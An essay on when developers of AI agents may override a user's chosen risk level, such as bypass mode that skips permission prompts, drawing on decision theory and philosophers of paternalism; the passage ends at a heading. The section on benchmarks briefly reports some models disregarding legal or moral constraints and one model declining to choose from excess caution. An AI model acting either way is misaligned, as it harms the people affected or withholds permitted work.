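# When AI Developers Should Override a User's Chosen Level of Agent Risk

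## What users choose and what overriding means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as language models combined with tools they can call. These tools may let an agent run commands on a computer, edit files, send email or spend money. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the agent, and the user is the person who gives it tasks.

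A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's advice, but an agent acts directly, so its mistakes can affect files, bank accounts and other people without a person checking first. Developers therefore give users some say over how much risk an agent takes, and some users choose a high level of risk. A developer overrides that choice by imposing a safety constraint the user has explicitly declined. The question is when a developer can justify doing so.

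### Two kinds of risk setting

The more familiar kind of setting determines what the agent may do without asking. At the cautious end, the agent stops before most actions and asks the user for approval through a permission prompt. In auto mode, a second model takes the user's place, checking each risky action and either allowing or blocking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a "middle path". In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts and, with small exceptions, without any other check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers all three modes, and OpenAI's Codex has close counterparts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewing agent as an alternative to choosing between frequent approvals and "Full Access". In OpenAI's documentation, "Full Access" means no approval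 prompts and no sandbox, the barrier that otherwise confines the agent to one part of the machine.

Developers could write one set of rules for everybody instead of letting users choose, but people differ, and no single rule can suit them all. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. It would frustrate a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would still allow too much for someone who never wants the details sent anywhere.

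Users get only a coarse choice, though. Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial ones often leave users with either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that they can hardly inspect or adjust. This limits what a developer can infer from a setting. A user who turns on bypass mode prefers it to the two or three alternatives on offer, but she may not want every risk that comes with it.

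The other kind of setting controls how much risk the agent takes within its permissions. If two agents have the same authority to book a flight, one may buy a cheap ticket with a forty-minute connection while the other pays more to fly direct. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine a user who asks for a restaurant reservation and adds "be risk averse!" Spelling out what that instruction means requires some decision theory.

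### Risk attitudes

A risk attitude is the weight that a decision-maker gives to bad outcomes against good ones when results are uncertain. The usual baseline is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the decision-maker values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action A, take each possible state of the world Sᵢ, multiply the utility of doing A in that state by the probability of the state, and add up the results:

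EU(A) = Σᵢ u(A | Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ)

Clatterbuck and colleagues use three bets, with payoffs in units of utility, to show how much this average leaves out:

- Bet A: flip a fair coin. Heads wins 10, tails loses 1.
- Bet B: flip a fair coin. Heads wins 1,000,010, tails loses 1,000,001.
- Bet C: draw one ball from a million. The single winning ball pays 5,499,999, and any other ball loses 1.

All three bets have an expected utility of 4.5. Someone who looks only at expected utility should therefore be indifferent among them, but hardly anyone is. Bet B produces an enormous loss half the time, while nearly everyone who takes Bet C loses a little.

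A risk-neutral decision-maker ignores this difference in spread. A risk-averse one accepts a lower average for more certainty, and might take a guaranteed 3 over Bet A. A risk-prone one prefers the wider spread. These decision-makers need not disagree about values or odds. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a medical example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient who values each remaining year of life equally can either lose 2 years for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble's average loss is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient takes it. Another patient refuses to risk losing 18 years. A growing number of decision theorists regard both choices as rational.

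One formal way to capture the second patient is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which Thoma sets out. For a gamble with a worse and a better result, it starts from the worse one and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of getting it:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) equals p², a chance of the better result counts for less than its probability, and the decision-maker is risk averse. Bet A then scores −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75, so she prefers the certain 3. Bet B's score drops to about −500,000.

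Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish this concern with worst cases from a dislike of unknown probabilities and from a policy of ignoring very improbable outcomes. That policy makes a user's settings hard to interpret. A user who follows it disregards tail risks, meaning small chances of very large losses, and an observer can't distinguish her from someone who has weighed the possible disaster and accepted it.

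Language models show risk attitudes even when nobody has specified one. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model was indifferent. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, which is risk averse, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly neutral. Most of the newest models maximise expected value, some with surprisingly little regard for legal or moral constraints in the scenario. Claude Opus 5 is more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often declined to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that users could pick a model by its risk profile. But every gamble in their tests had even odds, and a model that is neutral about a coin flip might treat a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe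 differently. They acknowledge that improbable extreme outcomes need separate study.

Users can shift these attitudes with prompts, but fine control is harder. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models scored in the mid-to-high 20s on a risk-taking scale when given neutral prompts, in the low 20s when told to be cautious, and between 30 and 45 when told to be aggressive. In the lottery experiments of *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the words "barely risky" had no effect on an agent, while "slightly risky" made it gamble even for very low rewards. A user who asks for slightly more risk may get far more than she meant, and a developer who then reduces it is arguably doing what she wanted.

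### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for setting an agent's risk attitude. In the first, the agent is the user's proxy and should choose as she would, with the same attitude to risk. An assistant that writes email and arranges meetings in her name fits this model, because it would misrepresent her if its appetite for risk were very different from hers. In the second, the agent is an off-the-shelf tool for getting good results, and the developer fixes its risk attitude or keeps it within narrow bounds. The user then exercises control by choosing among tools whose track records she can inspect.

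They illustrate the tool model with the menu of funds in a retirement plan. The American broker Charles Schwab published three model portfolios with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and the aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers pick their level of risk, but only from the range that experts were willing to endorse, so they can't put everything in stocks.

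The two models rest on different views of why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her adviser bet her savings on a long shot and won. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a strategy for having money later, but if she objects to the exposure itself, the adviser did something she did not want, and the profit does not undo it. Treating risk attitudes as only a strategy favours the tool model, while treating them as something a person values in itself favours the proxy model.

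Thoma considers more generally how anyone should take risks for another person. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude to risk. On the required view, they must use a particular attitude, whatever the other person thinks. On the deferential view, they must adopt the other person's own attitude. The proxy model is deferential, while the tool model is permissive or required. Buchak thinks we must defer when we know the other person's attitude. Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves, even if they are rational and fully informed. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when the decision would ordinarily belong to the other person, who may even have left instructions. An agent with explicit settings looks very much like that case. Deference among humans still has limits, however.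 Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him do it.

A programming agent does not fit neatly into either the proxy or the tool model. It resembles a proxy because its work goes out under the user's name, but it also resembles a tool because few users care whether it shares their temperament, so long as the code works and the data survive. A developer who overrides a user's setting must defend the decision under either model, but the defence differs. If the agent is a proxy, the developer must explain why they departed from the user's setting at all, whereas a tool comes with limits as part of the product, and the developer must show that those limits are good ones.

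### How strongly a developer can intervene

Developers have many ways to influence a user's risk short of forbidding it. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements for risk attitudes. At one extreme, the developer defers entirely to the user, and at the other, it fixes a single attitude for everyone. The options in between include deference with guardrails, which excludes attitudes the developer thinks unreasonable, and a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.

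Permissions need a scale too, and public health offers a precedent. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*, restates an "intervention ladder" that it first published in 2007. The ladder has eight rungs, from doing nothing to eliminating choice, and the higher a measure stands on it, the stronger the justification it needs. A comparable scale for agents has six steps, with the weakest at the top:

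| Intervention | What the developer does | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Warns the user about the dangers of a setting | No |
| Safer default | Starts sessions in a cautious mode that the user can change | No, unless it resets a choice she has already made |
| Friction before opting out | Makes her take extra steps to reach the risky setting | No, unless the steps put it out of practical reach |
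| Limit that lapses on a change of mode | Blocks some actions in one mode, while leaving her another mode without the block | No |
| Limit with no exit | Blocks or checks some actions in every mode | Yes, if she has declined the limit |
| Refusal of service | Withdraws the agent, entirely or for one kind of work | Yes, if accepting the constraint is the price of keeping it |

The lapsing limit is the hardest to classify. Auto mode in Claude Code has "hard denies", actions such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party, which the automated check is supposed never to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself. The agent has refused an instruction, but it has not taken away her risk setting, because the rule comes with auto mode and she can pick a different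 mode. If the developer withdrew the other mode, the same rule would become a limit she could not avoid by switching.

A limit that the user can't turn off can also be mild. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a few actions that still trigger a prompt in bypass mode, including commands to delete certain critical folders. This overrides a user who has asked for no prompts, but only slightly, since she can approve the deletion in a second. A single scale would conflate how easily the user can escape a constraint with how much it hinders her while it applies.

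Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and ladders*, argues that the Nuffield ladder is not a useful model for policy and is likely to produce poor decisions. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the ladder treats every intervention as reducing personal autonomy, when some increase it. For example, a clear warning about what an agent is going to delete can help a user do what she intends. The scale for agents therefore orders interventions by how much they constrain the user, not by whether they help her or work at all, and the least constraining one is not always the best.

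Some similar cases also don't count as overriding. An employer that disables bypass mode for its staff constrains them, but it is not the developer. A user who has never changed her settings has made no choice for the developer to override. A developer that never built a bypass mode has not taken one away, although a user who wanted one but never said so is just as constrained as if it had.

### The freelancer and her client's database

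By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. An example with invented figures will help test the arguments for and against overrides. A freelance programmer runs 2,000 agent sessions a year in bypass mode, and her agent has access to a client's live production database. In each session, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent destroys the database. Skipping the prompts saves her $5 worth of time per session. Losing the database would cost her $20,000 and her clients $200,000.

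| | Per session | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of skipping prompts | $5 | $10,000 |
| Her own expected loss | $2 | $4,000 |
| Her clients' expected loss | $20 | $40,000 |

On average she gains $3 per session, but she and her clients together lose $17. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. These calculations assume that permission prompts would have prevented the disaster, which favors prompts.

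Bypass mode can benefit her even if she is fairly risk-averse. If we treat dollars as utility and apply the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², it is still worth about $1 a session to her. With r(p) = p³, it costs her about $1 a session, and she should turn the prompts back on. So a developer who considered only her own money could not call her choice irrational without first knowing her attitude to risk.

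The choice may not be hers alone, because the database belongs to a client who may not know that she lets an agent work on it unsupervised. She can accept risks to her own savings, but she needs something more, such as the client's agreement, to have authority over the client's records.

It is also unclear whether her choice is informed. Nobody has shown her the 1 in 10,000 figure, and her own experience could mislead her. She has an 82% chance of getting through a full year without a disaster, and might then conclude that the risk is negligible. Or she might know the odds well and have decided that the time saved is worth the risk, and her setting would be the same either way.

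Whether bypass mode benefits her also depends on who pays for the losses. If she bears only her own $20,000 loss, she gains from using it. If a contract or a court made her cover her clients' losses too, and she had the money, each session would cost her $17 more than it gained, and she would have good reason to turn the prompts back on without any override.

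## Protecting users from their own choices

Suppose the freelancer's database belongs to her and contains nothing that belongs to her clients. If her agent destroys it, she loses $20,000 and nobody else loses anything. Bypass mode still saves her $10,000 worth of time a year, at an expected cost of $4,000. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone may stop an adult, for her own good, from taking a risk like this, though their examples are usually governments banning drugs or requiring seat belts.

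### Mill's unsafe bridge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". It gives others a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill applied the principle to individuals and society as well as the state, so a developer isn't exempt just because it isn't a government.

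John Stuart Mill thought an officer could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there was no time to warn him. He argued that this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

This example covers only cases where the officer can't give a warning and the harm is almost certain. Where there is only a danger of harm, Mill thought that only the person himself could judge whether his reasons were worth the risk. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

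The bridge example does not justify refusing the freelancer bypass mode altogether, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a database is a danger and not a certainty, and the developer has plenty of time to warn her when she picks her setting. The example applies much better when an agent is about to delete a critical folder. By then the loss is close, she probably doesn't know it is coming, and the agent works too fast for her to step in. The prompt that Claude Code still shows before such deletions in bypass mode pauses the agent briefly and lets her go ahead if she wants to.

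Mill's views on how far the state may regulate the sale of poisons also apply to warnings and friction. He accepted compulsory labels because a buyer would want to know that what he has bought is poisonous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, which would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He also thought that taxing drink purely to discourage drinkers differed only in degree from banning it. By the same reasoning, developers may state the odds plainly beside the bypass switch, but a fee or a long application form designed to put people off is a mild prohibition.

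Mill made one exception to his rule against interfering with choices that harm only the chooser. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. This reasoning does not extend to every irreversible loss. A freelancer who loses her database in bypass mode is as free as before, and she can leave that mode whenever she likes.

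### Feinberg and the voluntary choice

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, suggests a definition of paternalism with three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, some act Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

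The definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong. Because of the word "only", it excludes a developer that keeps prompts on partly to protect other people or to avoid lawsuits. Dworkin himself wonders whether this condition is too strict for people who act from several motives at once.

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to reconcile a dislike of paternalism with laws that nearly everyone accepts, such as prescription requirements for certain drugs. He began by listing five considerations for judging whether a risk is reasonable. They fit the freelancer's case quite well and also show how the relevant knowledge is divided between her and the developer.

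| Feinberg's consideration | The freelancer's case | Who can judge it better |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is the harm? | 1 in 10,000 per session | The developer, if it has records from many users |
| How serious is the harm? | $20,000 | The freelancer |
| How likely is the risk to achieve its goal? | Nearly certain, since skipping prompts does save time | Either |
| How much is the goal worth to her? | $5 a session | The freelancer |
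| Is there a less risky way to reach the goal? | Auto mode might save much of the same time | The developer, for the most part |

Feinberg called the value of the risk-taker's goal "the intimately personal factor", and thought it made the reasonableness of a risk very hard for outsiders to judge. He concluded that the state may stop someone from taking a risk only if it is extreme and also manifestly unreasonable in the parts that an outsider can assess.

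Even then, he wanted the state to judge whether the choice was really the person's own, not whether it was wise. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is free of coercion. Misinformation, compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary, so most choices fall somewhere between fully voluntary and completely involuntary. A diner who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt is at the involuntary end.

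Feinberg tested this with the example of a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If the patient replies that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and the state can stop him because he isn't choosing what he thinks he is choosing. If he replies that he wants the harm, his answer is odd enough that others can presume something is wrong with him and stop him until he convinces an objective panel otherwise. Feinberg found the reply that the pleasure is worth the risk the most troublesome, and would generally let that patient take the drug, as he would let smokers smoke. He thought the state should keep confronting smokers with the medical facts, and might make smoking harder or less attractive, but should not ban it.

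Suppose one user turns on an AI agent's bypass mode because she wrongly believes the agent can't reach her backups. Another knows it can, but turns the mode on anyway because she thinks the time saved is worth the risk. Feinberg would correct the first user, and if necessary delay her until she understood, but he would let the second proceed. His position is soft paternalism, which permits interfering with someone's choice for her own good only when that choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary.

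Feinberg's later standard sets a threshold for how voluntary a choice must be, and the threshold rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm, as Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. This standard suits software well. A single click may be enough to let an agent edit files that the user can restore. Before letting an agent delete the only copy of a database, the developer could reasonably want evidence that the user knows it is the only copy.

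Arneson thinks soft paternalists are open to objections from two sides. Someone who rejects all paternalism can argue that nobody would let the United States send troops into Mexico just because its government based domestic policies on false theories. If a nation's sovereignty covers foolish and ill-informed decisions, it is unclear why a person's should not. A driver who races down a foggy road on impulse may even be proud of being impulsive, and he will resent being told that the choice wasn't his.

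I find that analogy weaker for agents.

The racing driver knows roughly how dangerous fog makes a road, but a user who is wrong about what her agent can access may misjudge the risk she is taking, and would usually be glad to be corrected.

From the other side, a hard paternalist can ask why so much should depend on whether a choice barely counts as voluntary enough or barely fails to. Depending on luck, a person's life can go very well with little deliberation or end in disaster despite careful deliberation.

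### The case for overriding informed choices

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism on the grounds that people often reason so badly about how to reach their own goals that a government would serve those goals better by stopping them from acting on their decisions. According to a critical review from the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, she argues that people look for evidence that confirms what they believe, care too little about the future, and are too optimistic about the risks they face. In her view, more information and gentle prods towards better choices generally don't correct these faults, so the government should make some choices impossible, or at least very difficult.

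This is a serious challenge to Feinberg, who relies heavily on telling people the facts. The freelancer might read the 1 in 10,000 figure, agree with it, and still feel after a year without trouble that disasters happen to other people. If she wants above all to keep her database, a developer that forces prompts on her helps her do that. In Dworkin's terms this is weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose to reach their ends. A strong paternalist would also correct the ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

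Arneson's argument for hard paternalism doesn't assume that people reason badly. He argues that some interferences take away far more control than others. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law barely reduces a driver's control over his life. When an interference is slight and the harm it prevents is huge, Arneson regards an absolute ban on paternalism as "fanaticism".

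Arneson's main example is a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg had defended such laws without appeal to hard paternalism, on the grounds that some walkers would wear dull clothes without thinking, the public would pay hospital bills, and hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson removes these reasons one at a time. In his version, everyone knows the danger, the walkers must buy insurance, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, and concludes that preventing harm to reckless walkers is enough to justify it. Russ Shafer-Landau reports a milder change of mind in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), where he says that Feinberg had once convinced him but that he is now less sure.

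The hunting example is persuasive because a person's life matters far more than the colour of his jacket, but few decisions about agents are so lopsided. Permission prompts would take up $10,000 worth of the freelancer's time a year, which is more than her expected loss. Arneson's argument is much better support for one confirmation before an agent deletes a critical folder, since confirming takes a moment and might save years of work.

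He also notes that people differ greatly in their ability to choose well, through no fault of their own. A strict rule against paternalism therefore most benefits people who are already good at choosing. Experienced programmers gain from a freely available bypass mode, while some of the harm it causes falls on beginners who hardly know what a production database is.

The essay *Against Paternalism* objects to Conly's hard paternalism on the grounds that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not just caring about their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that autonomy also affects what counts as being better off. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, the freelancer who is forced to keep her database still loses something. Arneson accepts that autonomy is an important part of a good life but doesn't think it always outweighs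 the other parts.

People also value different things. According to course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that the law has no justification for forcing a man to wear a seat belt if he fully appreciates the danger and values convenience more than anything else. It may have one if he hasn't grasped how badly he could be hurt. An observer can't tell which is true from the unfastened belt alone, and a developer can't tell from a bypass setting alone whether a user understands the risk.

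The paternalist can also be wrong. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, considers one of the strongest objections to it to be that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. A developer may know the average rate of disasters but not that a particular user backs up her database every night, so that losing it would cost her $50 rather than $20,000. The developer's own interests may also distort its judgement. Bad publicity may make it too cautious, because deleted databases make headlines and the hours users waste on approval prompts rarely do. A developer that earns more when agents run unattended may instead be tempted to allow too much risk. Mill saw the same problem with sellers of alcohol, and thought their interest in promoting drunkenness justified state regulation.

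Conly says that flaws in reasoning are common to all people, and so give no reason to put one group in power over others. She wants a democratically elected government to make the rules. A software company's staff have the same flaws as its customers, and nobody elected them. Her argument could support a law requiring permission prompts, but a company would need an extra premise to impose them on its own authority. The company's better data on accidents might supply that premise, though only for questions of probability.

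### Nudges and the way out

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler also start from the fact that people make poor decisions, but they would rather influence choices than restrict them. They call this approach libertarian paternalism. Its main tool is the nudge, which they define as any aspect of how a choice is arranged that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension automatically while letting them leave easily. Dworkin doubts that this is paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty.

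Developers can't avoid influencing users, because an agent has to start in some mode. They can make the cautious mode the default, put the risky one in a menu, and show the odds of something going wrong next to the switch. These measures are nudges as long as users can still change modes easily, which they can't if the switch is in a configuration file that takes an afternoon to find.

Some critics object that nudges exploit bad reasoning. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stay with whatever they are given, and it doesn't teach anyone to reason better. Users may also fail to notice that someone is steering them. Telling them may solve this second problem without making the nudge much less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after the researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. If the result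 holds for software, a developer can explain why its agent starts in a cautious mode and most users will still leave it there.

But an override applies to someone who, like the freelancer, has already seen the default and rejected it. The developer can remind her of the danger or tell her about new accidents, but if it keeps switching her back, opting out takes more and more effort until it is no longer easy. Nudging can reduce the number of people who use bypass mode, but it can't justify blocking someone who insists on using it.

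Users can also ask to be held to stricter limits. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The freelancer could tell her agent on a calm morning to refuse any request she makes after midnight to turn off prompts. If it refuses her at one in the morning, she may be annoyed, but the developer is enforcing a rule she set herself.

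### Declining to supply an option

A developer that leaves bypass mode out of its product might deny that it is being paternalistic, because it hasn't interfered with the freelancer's computer. She can still run whatever commands she likes, by hand or with another company's agent. A financial adviser who won't help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency can defend himself in the same way.

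Dworkin discusses two family cases that make this defence plausible. In one, a father doubts that his daughter can manage money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to use it in her interests. She had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with her liberty. In the other, a wife hides her own sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, can't take them. Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty or autonomy. The developer is in a similar position, because it is entitled to design its own software and users have no obvious prior right to a version without prompts.

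Seana Shiffrin, in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000), looks at motive instead. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because she thinks her judgement is better. Refusing to help can therefore be paternalistic, as interfering can. *Internal and External Paternalism* also defines paternalism so that omissions can count. But Shiffrin doesn't consider it paternalistic to refuse to help with something because one doesn't want to be part of it. She defends courts that won't enforce grossly unfair contracts on this ground, since a court may be refusing to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one rather than protecting the weaker party from a foolish bargain.

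Suppose two developers both leave out bypass mode. The managers at one think their customers are too careless to be trusted with it. The engineers at the other don't want to build something that wipes out people's work. Only the managers act paternalistically by Shiffrin's test. Outsiders will struggle to apply the test, since a company has many motives and will advertise the most flattering one. The freelancer loses the same time in either case. She can use Shiffrin's account to decide whether the developer has insulted her judgement, but not whether the product serves her well.

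M. Todd Henderson's "The Nanny Corporation" (2009) is more favorable to private paternalism. Henderson argues that companies are often better than governments at regulating unhealthy habits such as smoking. Companies bear some of the cost of a bad rule, and people who dislike the rule can switch to a competitor much more easily than they can escape a national law.

This defence holds only if there is a competitor. Mill similarly thought that producers and sellers should be perfectly free, with buyers' freedom to go elsewhere as the check on them. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a few companies and models to dominate AI agents, at least at first, so that a handful of people would in effect make decisions once spread across millions, with little democratic oversight. If every capable agent came with the same compulsory prompts, the freelancer would have to accept them or do without an agent.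 The prompts would then bind her much as a regulation does, but without a legislature having passed them or voters being able to remove them.

Claude Code and Codex both currently have a mode without permission prompts, so a user whom one company refuses can try the other, though switching is harder if she has built her working habits around one agent or a client insists on it. A developer acting alone can therefore fairly plausibly claim that it is limiting its own product and not her liberty. That claim would be weaker if its main competitors adopted the same limit.

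Removing a mode is also different from never offering it. Mill wrote, in a discussion of contracts and marriage, that someone who encourages another person to rely on him to keep acting in a certain way takes on new moral obligations, which other considerations may override but which he can't ignore. A developer that has sold its agent partly on its bypass mode owes users at least some notice before removing it, and a better reason than a newcomer would need for leaving it out.

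### Buchak's carpool

However much freedom users have, developers must choose a level of risk for those who haven't expressed a preference. Under Lara Buchak's Risk Principle, which Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, someone deciding for another person should assume that person has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. If they know the person's attitude is different, they should use that instead.

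Buchak illustrates the principle with a carpool. She is due to drive several people and finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. She would need everyone's permission to drive them without working belts. But she wouldn't need permission to stop and fix the belts and arrive late, even if they all turned out to have preferred the risk. Buchak treats this asymmetry as part of our common moral framework and does not derive it from a more basic principle.

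She infers that someone deciding for a group should defer to its most risk-averse reasonable member. A developer shipping one default to millions of people is in that position, so the principle supports starting them all in a cautious mode. Because the principle counts only reasonable members, a user who wanted to approve every keystroke would not set the default for everyone.

Once the freelancer has chosen bypass mode knowing what it involves, Buchak's principle no longer supports caution. She is like a passenger who knows the seat belts are broken and still asks the driver to go. A developer that uses the principle to justify its default can't also use it to override a user whose attitude to risk it knows.

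The developer may not know her attitude to risk, because her setting also reflects what she believes about the odds. Suppose the freelancer has the strong risk aversion, r(p) = p³, that makes bypass mode a bad deal for her at the true odds, but she thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million. Each session then looks worth $4.94 to her. A developer that followed her attitude and used the right odds would turn the prompts on. But it can't infer her attitude from a single setting, so it would do better to tell her the odds and see whether she changes her mind.

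Clatterbuck and colleagues question the asymmetry. A developer choosing a default can make two kinds of mistake, as can anyone choosing a medical test. They describe one tuberculosis test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick people, and another that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and misses 1% of sick people. Neither test is simply safer, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to treat a healthy person or to leave a sick one untreated.

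Clatterbuck and colleagues question Buchak's assumption that exposing people to a loss is a worse mistake than making them miss a gain. A financial planner who is more cautious than her client lowers his chance of losing his savings, but also his chance of a much larger retirement income. Both outcomes involve money, so Clatterbuck and colleagues see no reason why losing some of what he has should matter much more than missing what he could have gained. Assuming that it does is already strongly risk averse, so a developer who makes this assumption is using its own attitude to risk to decide what counts as a safe default.

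The objection has some force for agents, because the benefits of autonomy are large and easy to overlook. Compulsory prompts would cost the freelancer $10,000 of time each year, a loss as real as the $20,000 an accident would cost her. But there is still a case for a cautious default, because a user who finds the prompts tedious can turn them off in a minute, while one who learns about bypass mode by losing a database can't undo the loss. The carpool offers no such remedy, since the passengers can't recover the time they spent waiting. A cautious default for an agent is therefore easier to defend than Buchak's late arrival, provided that the user really can change it.

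Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer could responsibly sell a hypothetical AI financial assistant that puts all of a client's money into Powerball lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. The client would very probably lose everything, and would have a minuscule chance of winning billions. Anyone who takes risks on another person's behalf owes that person a duty of care, and breaches it by being reckless, which means knowing about a danger and failing to take adequate precautions. Although a client who makes an informed choice takes on some of the responsibility, Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers might have paternalistic reasons not to offer the most extreme options, a point they admit is controversial. They give no general rule for where to stop, because the answer depends on the stakes and the setting.

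The lottery assistant is an easier case than bypass mode. Lottery tickets lose money on average, so a client who buys them as an investment has probably misunderstood something, and Feinberg would want to check. If the client does understand and just enjoys the thought of winning billions, the developer can still decline to build the assistant, and he can buy the tickets himself. The freelancer gains on average from bypass mode, so the developer can't assume she has made a mistake.

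### If only the freelancer can lose

If the freelancer faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000, these writers would disagree less about her case than one might expect. Mill would tell her the odds and leave her alone. Feinberg would first make sure that she understood them, and would want more assurance if the database were her only copy. Sunstein and Thaler would turn the prompts on by default and make them easy to switch off. Buchak would have the developer follow the freelancer's attitude to risk once it knew what that was. Even Conly would have little reason to stop the freelancer from switching the prompts off. Sunstein's review of Conly's book, quoted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, describes her as judging interventions by their costs and benefits. Here the prompts would cost $10,000 a year to prevent $4,000 of expected losses.

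Risk aversion complicates that calculation but doesn't clearly reverse its result. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a single coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred of them. The freelancer takes 2,000 small gambles a year. With the weighting r(p) = p³, bypass mode is about $1 worse per session than keeping the prompts if she judges the sessions separately, or $2,000 worse over the year. If she applies the same weighting to the year's total result, it is only about $130 worse. A developer that looked at single sessions could call her choice unreasonable even though the two options are nearly equal over a year.

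These philosophers disagree more when disaster is more likely. Bypass mode breaks even for her on average when the chance of disaster is 1 in 4,000 per session. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000, so that bypass mode costs her $30,000 a year more than it saves, and she understands this but wants it anyway because she can't stand being interrupted. Mill and Feinberg would let her have it. Conly would say she was defeating her own goals, unless working undisturbed really is worth that much to her. Arneson could support a constraint if it prevented most of the loss and rarely interrupted her. Shiffrin would let the developer refuse because it didn't want to build a tool that does this to people. But if the developer refused because it thought she had chosen badly, Shiffrin would not let it claim that it had respected her judgement.

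## When consent to an agent's risk is valid

Mill, Feinberg and Buchak would all let the freelancer use bypass mode if she understood the risk and chose it freely. But the developer sees only a click in a settings menu. The freelancer may have clicked without knowing what the switch does, or because a client demanded faster work. Her consent is valid if it releases the developer from a duty it would otherwise owe her, such as the duty not to expose her files to damage. Philosophers have worked out the conditions for valid consent mainly in medicine, where a surgeon's incision would be assault without the patient's consent.

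### Conditions from medicine

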